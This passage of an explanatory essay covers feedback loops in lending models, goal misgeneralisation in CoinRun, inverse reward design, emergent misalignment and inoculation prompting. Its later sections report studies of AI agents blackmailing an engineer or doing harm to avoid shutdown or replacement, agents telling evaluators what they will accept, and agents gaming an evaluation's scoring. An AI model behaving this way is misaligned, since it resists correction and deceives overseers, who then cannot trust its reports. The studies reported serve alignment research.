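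| Model | Squared error before people respond | Squared error after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Anticipates the response, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Anticipates the response, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| The same, then retrained twice | 10.7 | 2.5 |

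Retraining eventually did almost as well as using the true costs, but its first two models performed terribly. When the researchers retrained on only the latest round of data, the model never stabilised. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes variants that add a penalty to prevent large jumps between rounds. Rough knowledge of the costs also helped. The model in the row with wrong costs used estimates that were double the true values and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, yet it avoided the worst errors, and retraining soon corrected most of the rest.

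A stable point may also perform poorly. At the bank's stable point, 20% of borrowers default and the average squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicted a risk of zero and charged everyone the lowest rate, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. Retraining does not reach this better outcome, because each round treats the current borrowers' behaviour as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable point is close to the best one when ε is small enough compared with γ. For stronger responses, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

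To find the better option, the bank has to know what would happen at interest rates it does not currently charge. This is a question about interventions, and the bank can answer it by experimenting or by modelling how borrowers respond.

### Leading people to improve

Besides predicting who will repay, the lender may want more people to be able to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines the improvement a rule produces as the average outcome after people respond to it minus the average outcome before. People who raise their scores without improving the outcome are only gaming the rule.

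Suppose the lender rewards people who build up savings of their own. The rule reduces defaults if savings help people repay when they lose a job, but not if careful people merely tend both to save and to repay. The lender's records may fit both explanations equally well.

Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Suppose we know which variables are directly linked but not which way the causation runs. Suppose also that we have a procedure that always finds a rule that produces improvement, or correctly reports that there is none, using the data and how hard it is for people to make each change. To find the direction of the link between saving and repaying, we run the procedure to look for a rule that improves repayment when people can change only their saving. If it finds one, saving causes repayment; otherwise, repayment causes saving. Running the procedure once for each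 link gives the whole causal graph.

The theorem assumes that wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. It also applies only to a procedure that works for every choice of outcome and costs, so a lender that finds one good rule by luck has not necessarily discovered a causal graph. Miller and colleagues conclude that attempts without some kind of causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, but stress that they have not shown the task to be computationally hard.

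Predicting what a rule will achieve requires knowing how hard each possible response is, as well as what it causes. Suppose paying phone bills on time does not itself help people repay a loan, but keeping a budget does. Rewarding punctual payment will then reduce defaults if budgeting is the easiest way to pay on time, but not if it is easier to get a relative to pay the bills.

The lender can get some of this causal knowledge from people's responses. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who uses people's attempts to raise their scores to learn which features affect the outcome. If many applicants save more because of the rule but repay no more often, saving probably does not make people repay.

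### When retraining is enough

Retraining is a reasonable way to handle shifts caused by people if they respond mildly, the correct answers arrive quickly, errors in the meantime are tolerable, and the model only needs to predict well under the rule in use. Under these conditions, the system needs no model of anyone's motives.

Loans often fail the speed condition. If a loan runs for six months and the trick of borrowing savings spreads in one month, the lender in the table may spend months approving groups with a 40% default rate instead of 20% before its records show the problem.

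Retraining also cannot predict how people will respond to a rule that has never been tried, which was Lucas's concern. To predict that, the lender needs either a model of what people want and what they must spend or do to get it, or a trial on a small group. A trial may mislead, because moneylenders have little reason to lend savings for a week to a few hundred people but may well do so once the whole country uses the rule. If the lender wants people to become more likely to repay, it also needs to know what causes repayment.

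The necessary model of motives can be quite simple. Everyone in these examples wants the loan or the reward, so their aim is obvious, unlike many unstated aims of the people who give a system its task. The difficulty of changing behaviour is harder to find out, but engineers can measure it and build it into the training, as in Kenya, so the system doesn't have to infer it. Even a good model of people's aims and difficulties has limits. Lucas warned that nobody can reliably predict how people will respond to a policy that follows no announced pattern, because nobody knows what they will expect.

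## Inferring what the people who set the task wanted

The purpose behind a task can be much harder to infer than a loan applicant's aim, because a reward, an example or a request conveys only part of that purpose. When conditions change, everything the system has received may fit two purposes that now call for different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of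 the level.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent after a shift but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, such as an agent becoming clumsy and falling into a pit, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same 10 points on every training level, so agents could not have learned the difference from more levels of the same kind. They learned the second rule, apparently because it was easier. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level even when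 the coin's position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth.

A success rate can be misleading, because the coin may lie in the agent's path and an agent that ignores it will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate isn't necessarily evidence that it partly understood the task.

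A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents still headed for the corner unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this wrong, because nobody could tell from the training mazes alone whether the colour or the shape mattered. That depends on what the designers wanted the line for.

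### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the conditions the designer had in mind when writing it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight through lava.

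They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they are thinking of:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice's test field has a path over 10 cells of dirt and a shortcut over 6 cells of grass. Each cell of dirt carries a penalty of 1 point. The robot initially thinks the penalty for a cell of grass is equally likely to be 3 points or 1. Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot over the grass, but she wrote one that sends it over the dirt. With β = 0.5, there is a 98% chance she would do this if the grass penalty is 3, since the total penalty is then 10 points for the dirt path and 18 for the shortcut. If the grass penalty is 1, the chance is only 12%.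 The robot should now be 89% sure that the grass penalty is 3.

The robot learns nothing about how Alice values lava, because the field has none. Her reward formula would have produced the same behaviour there whatever she thought of lava, so the robot's estimate of lava's value doesn't change, even if her formula sets it to zero.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a cell of lava being worth −5, 0 or +5 points. The target is worth 20 points. In a new place, the direct route crosses 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, and a detour crosses 10 cells of dirt.

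| True value of a cell of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | 10 |
| 0, as written | 16 | 10 |
| +5 | 26 | 10 |

A robot that takes the reward literally calculates 16 points for the direct route and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average over all three possibilities also calculates 16 for that route and does the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make their robot choose the route with the best worst-case score, which is the detour. The inference shows only that the value of lava is unknown, so avoiding it takes a separate decision about risk.

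In their simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each new map was lava. Robots that used the inference avoided the lava more reliably than robots that took the reward literally. The inference also worked when the robot received 50 sensor readings for each cell instead of the name of the terrain. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

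A robot that uses this method avoids whatever its designer didn't consider, even something good like a pot of gold. The method also needs information about which conditions the designer had in mind, and a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments. The robot combines these into an estimate of the true reward, so the designer doesn't have to find a single reward that works in all of them.

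People also perform a task differently when they are teaching it than when they are just doing it, as Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments in *Showing versus Doing*. Standard algorithms learned more from the teaching demonstrations, even though they take no account of the difference. Someone who wanted to teach the CoinRun agent about coins would probably not put the coin at the end of every level.

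All of this is modelling of motives in a strong sense, but the researchers did much of it themselves by supplying the formula for how people choose rewards and leaving the robot to fill in the numbers.

### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Nobody gives a language model a formula like that. But it learns from text that people wrote for many different purposes, and it may have learned which purposes go with which text.

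In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

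Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The answers were nearly identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the apparent reason for writing them.

One can treat flawed code as evidence about whether the assistant that wrote it is malicious. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious, and a malicious assistant inserts flaws 90% of the time while a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability that the assistant is malicious is 48%, and after two it is 99%. But if the user asks for flawed code to teach with, a well-meaning assistant also inserts flaws 90% of the time, so the flaws are not evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%.

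The control does not always give such a clear result. Nadaf trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on both datasets. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the unexplained insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the code for teaching. The stated purpose made no visible difference to the outcome in this model, and if anything the results ran opposite to what was expected. Nadaf did find the expected difference in a more sensitive measurement of how much the first training step favours misaligned answers over aligned ones, but it was small. The unexplained code pushed about 7% harder towards misaligned answers.

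### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the teaching control into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both in other subjects too. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but hardly ever used capitals.

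They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention flaws had no effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model normally "perceives" malign intent in the data, and that the instruction explains it away. On this view, the request for teaching material in the earlier experiment was also an inoculation.

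One of the three data sets fits that explanation poorly. It contains odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but no harmful answers. Training on it still caused some misalignment. Few people would conclude that someone is malicious because they love recorder solos, so whatever links odd tastes to misalignment inside the model must be looser than a sensible inference about motives.

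### Training on behaviour and training on reasons

If the apparent reason for a behaviour affects how a model generalises, developers might do better to state the reason they want. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic on scenarios in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by misbehaving. In one, the agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the test runs. The researchers trained it on various kinds of conversation, with these results:

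| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, the AI behaves well and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

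(A token is a word or part of a word.) The second row is surprising because the training barely helped, even though every example showed the AI declining to misbehave in a situation much like the tests. The advice data are even more interesting for distribution shift, because the AI faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. They worked as well as 28 times as much data from scenarios similar to the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests for misbehaviour.

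The developer ran these tests itself, and the rows differ in more than whether the AI gives reasons. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it. The revised answers may be better in many ways, so the drop from 19% to 1% can't be attributed to explanation alone.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a cleaner comparison. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of the tastes. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political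 questions. The cheese statements fit either value, just as the CoinRun levels fit either goal, so the explanation in the documents determined which value each copy learned.

They then tested the method in scenarios where an agent learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Training on documents about the intended principles, followed by examples of good behaviour, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training without the documents, on examples that included the model's reasoning, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14%, respectively. With far more examples, this second method matched the first in the newer model.

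Li and colleagues started from a document with five rules. Adding explanations and adding more detailed rules both made the models behave better, but explanations did more to prevent one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify something harmful. In the older Qwen model, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

OpenAI got discouraging results from a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including their reasons for doing so, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two copies differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, they did no better or worse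 than a copy trained on neither set. Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the intended behaviour, whereas OpenAI followed them with training in mathematics and coding and deliberately left out safety training. Training a model on reasons for behaving well may have little effect unless it is also trained to act on them.

### Inferences or associations?

All these results could also arise without any inference about motives. Malicious instructions, insecure code and harmful advice often occur near each other in training text, so making one more likely may make the others more likely too.

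Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making a behaviour less surprising, since training changes a model more when the correct answer was improbable. For a simple choice between two languages, training pushes the model towards the correct one in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.1% normally and 95% when instructed to, the instruction reduces the push from 0.999 to 0.05. The model then has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish, but it still learns to use capital letters because those remain improbable.

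A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, supports this. In a test with playful and brief answers, instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it more afterwards.

Tan and colleagues also showed that inoculation can work through an arbitrary association. They first taught a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". The Bob sentence then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, though the Alice sentence had a weaker effect. Small changes in wording also matter. Instructions that mentioned malice prevented emergent misalignment more fully than those that only mentioned being evil, which is odd if the model is reasoning about intent.

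The most striking evidence for associations comes from de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small Qwen model to put a box around its final answers to mathematics questions, then counted how often it did so on other subjects:

| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
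| A sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| An irrelevant sentence about a larger set of problems | 62.5% |

The irrelevant sentence gives no reason for anything, yet it produced more than half the effect. Other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation. Any study that reports a benefit from stated reasons therefore needs a control with irrelevant text of the same kind. Even the sentence that worked best gives a rule rather than a motive, since it doesn't mention why anyone would want boxes.

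Some findings fit the inference account better. Nadaf compared how a model processes the same text when it is told that the speaker is reckless and when it is told that the speaker is careful. The difference was similar in four unrelated domains, so the model seems to represent the type of speaker in a general way before any harmful training. When Nadaf removed this difference from the model's activity throughout training on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the removal may have blocked more than a judgement about the speaker.

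Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad advice over four domains instead of one, and broad misalignment increased. This would be expected if the model treats the data as evidence about its author, because someone who gives bad advice in several domains is more likely to have a bad character than someone who gives bad advice only about medicine. The increase could also occur without any inference about an author, because bad advice across four domains may be easier to store as one general tendency than as four separate ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument from earlier work that general misalignment fits the training data with lower error than a narrow habit does, and is more stable.

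The two accounts are partly compatible. If a model's associations track which kinds of people write which kinds of text, it will behave in many situations as if it had inferred the writer's purpose. That would be a behavioural model of motives, in the first section's terms. None of these experiments shows explicit reasoning about motives. The difference between association and explicit reasoning matters when conditions change, because an association with certain words may fail when somebody expresses the same purpose in an unfamiliar way. Kutasov and colleagues found something like this in the blackmail scenarios and similar ones. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on what is right.

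### Asking instead of guessing

When the evidence does not settle what someone wants, the system can ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected questions to the designer to be the most important use of their method. If the robot in the lava example knew the true value of lava, it would take the detour in the first case and the direct route in the other two, for an average of 17.3 points. The cautious robot always gets 10, so the answer is worth up to 7.3 points to it. A robot that accepts the risk gets 16 on average by driving straight across, so the answer is worth only 1.3 points to it.

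Language models can ask for clarification in plain words, but in the abstention tests described earlier they often answered even after noticing that information was missing. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues reported in 2025 that the coding agents they tested struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, but did considerably better on the incomplete ones when they could ask the user questions.

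These tests mostly concern missing facts, which a careful reader can notice in the request itself. A missing purpose is harder to notice. The CoinRun agent had a rule that had worked on every level it had seen, and a coin in the middle of the screen did not make that rule harder to follow. The agent would have seen a reason to ask only if it had represented at least two things its designers might have wanted. Such an agent might not have to ask, since it could pick up the coin on its way to the end of the level.

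### Telling evaluators what they will accept

An agent might understand its situation perfectly, including what people want from it, and still do something else. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind about honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper, whose authors include Richens and Everitt, addresses a question that their theorem on robust agents leaves open. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, but training might produce an agent with a different goal that happened to earn the same reward.

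Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. In their example, an agent has to judge whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer checks its answers and rewards those that match the engineer's own best judgement. The agent could be honest and report what it believes about the code, or it could be what they call an evaluation simulator and report what the engineer will believe.

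Suppose the engineer correctly judges all 1,000 pieces of code in training. Capable agents of both kinds then give the same 1,000 answers and get the same reward. Later the agents receive 100 pieces with subtle bugs, and the engineer would miss the bugs in 60 of them. The honest agent reports bugs in all 100. The simulator reports bugs in 40 and says the other 60 are fine, although it may know about every bug. If the engineer is still giving out rewards, the simulator is rewarded for all 100 answers and the honest agent for only 40.

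The theorem generalises this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, and the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training, the method may produce the simulator. No feedback on behaviour can rule this out, because the two agents behave identically wherever there is feedback. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, with "what the engineer will accept" in place of the right-hand end of the level.

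The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. An engineer who always misses a certain kind of bug will reward the agent for missing it too. Every agent that gets the highest possible reward is then a simulator, and the honest agent gets less reward because it reports those bugs.

A better causal model is no protection, because the simulator has to model both how the code works and how the engineer judges it, and that model may well be complete and accurate. Friedl and colleagues do prove that a capable enough agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding correct answers is therefore sensible where people can check them, but it doesn't determine what happens where they can't.

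The first result is only that training "may" produce the simulator, with no probability given. Real training methods favour some policies over others. The CoinRun agents learned the easier rule, and honesty might be the easier rule here because it doesn't require a model of the engineer, or the harder one if it is simpler to learn which bugs engineers notice than which bugs exist. Developers can also use more than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest examining a system's internal activity and giving feedback on it, but they do not offer a solution.

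### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The failures in this section have different causes. The CoinRun agents had no information showing that the coin was the point of the game. Better information about the designers' purpose would have helped if the agents had used it. An evaluation simulator already models what people want and uses this to predict what they will reward, so a more accurate model of their wishes and blind spots makes it better at misleading them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been in a similar position, since an agent can find out how an evaluation is scored without doing what the evaluators want.

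Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can know what its developers want without reliably acting on it. They used documents to teach models what the developers wanted and why. The documents reduced misbehaviour much less on their own than when combined with examples of acting on those principles. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models using the same approach, then trained them further on harmless, unrelated material. This could erase the good behaviour while leaving performance on difficult science questions intact. The behaviour lasted better in models that had also been trained on the documents.
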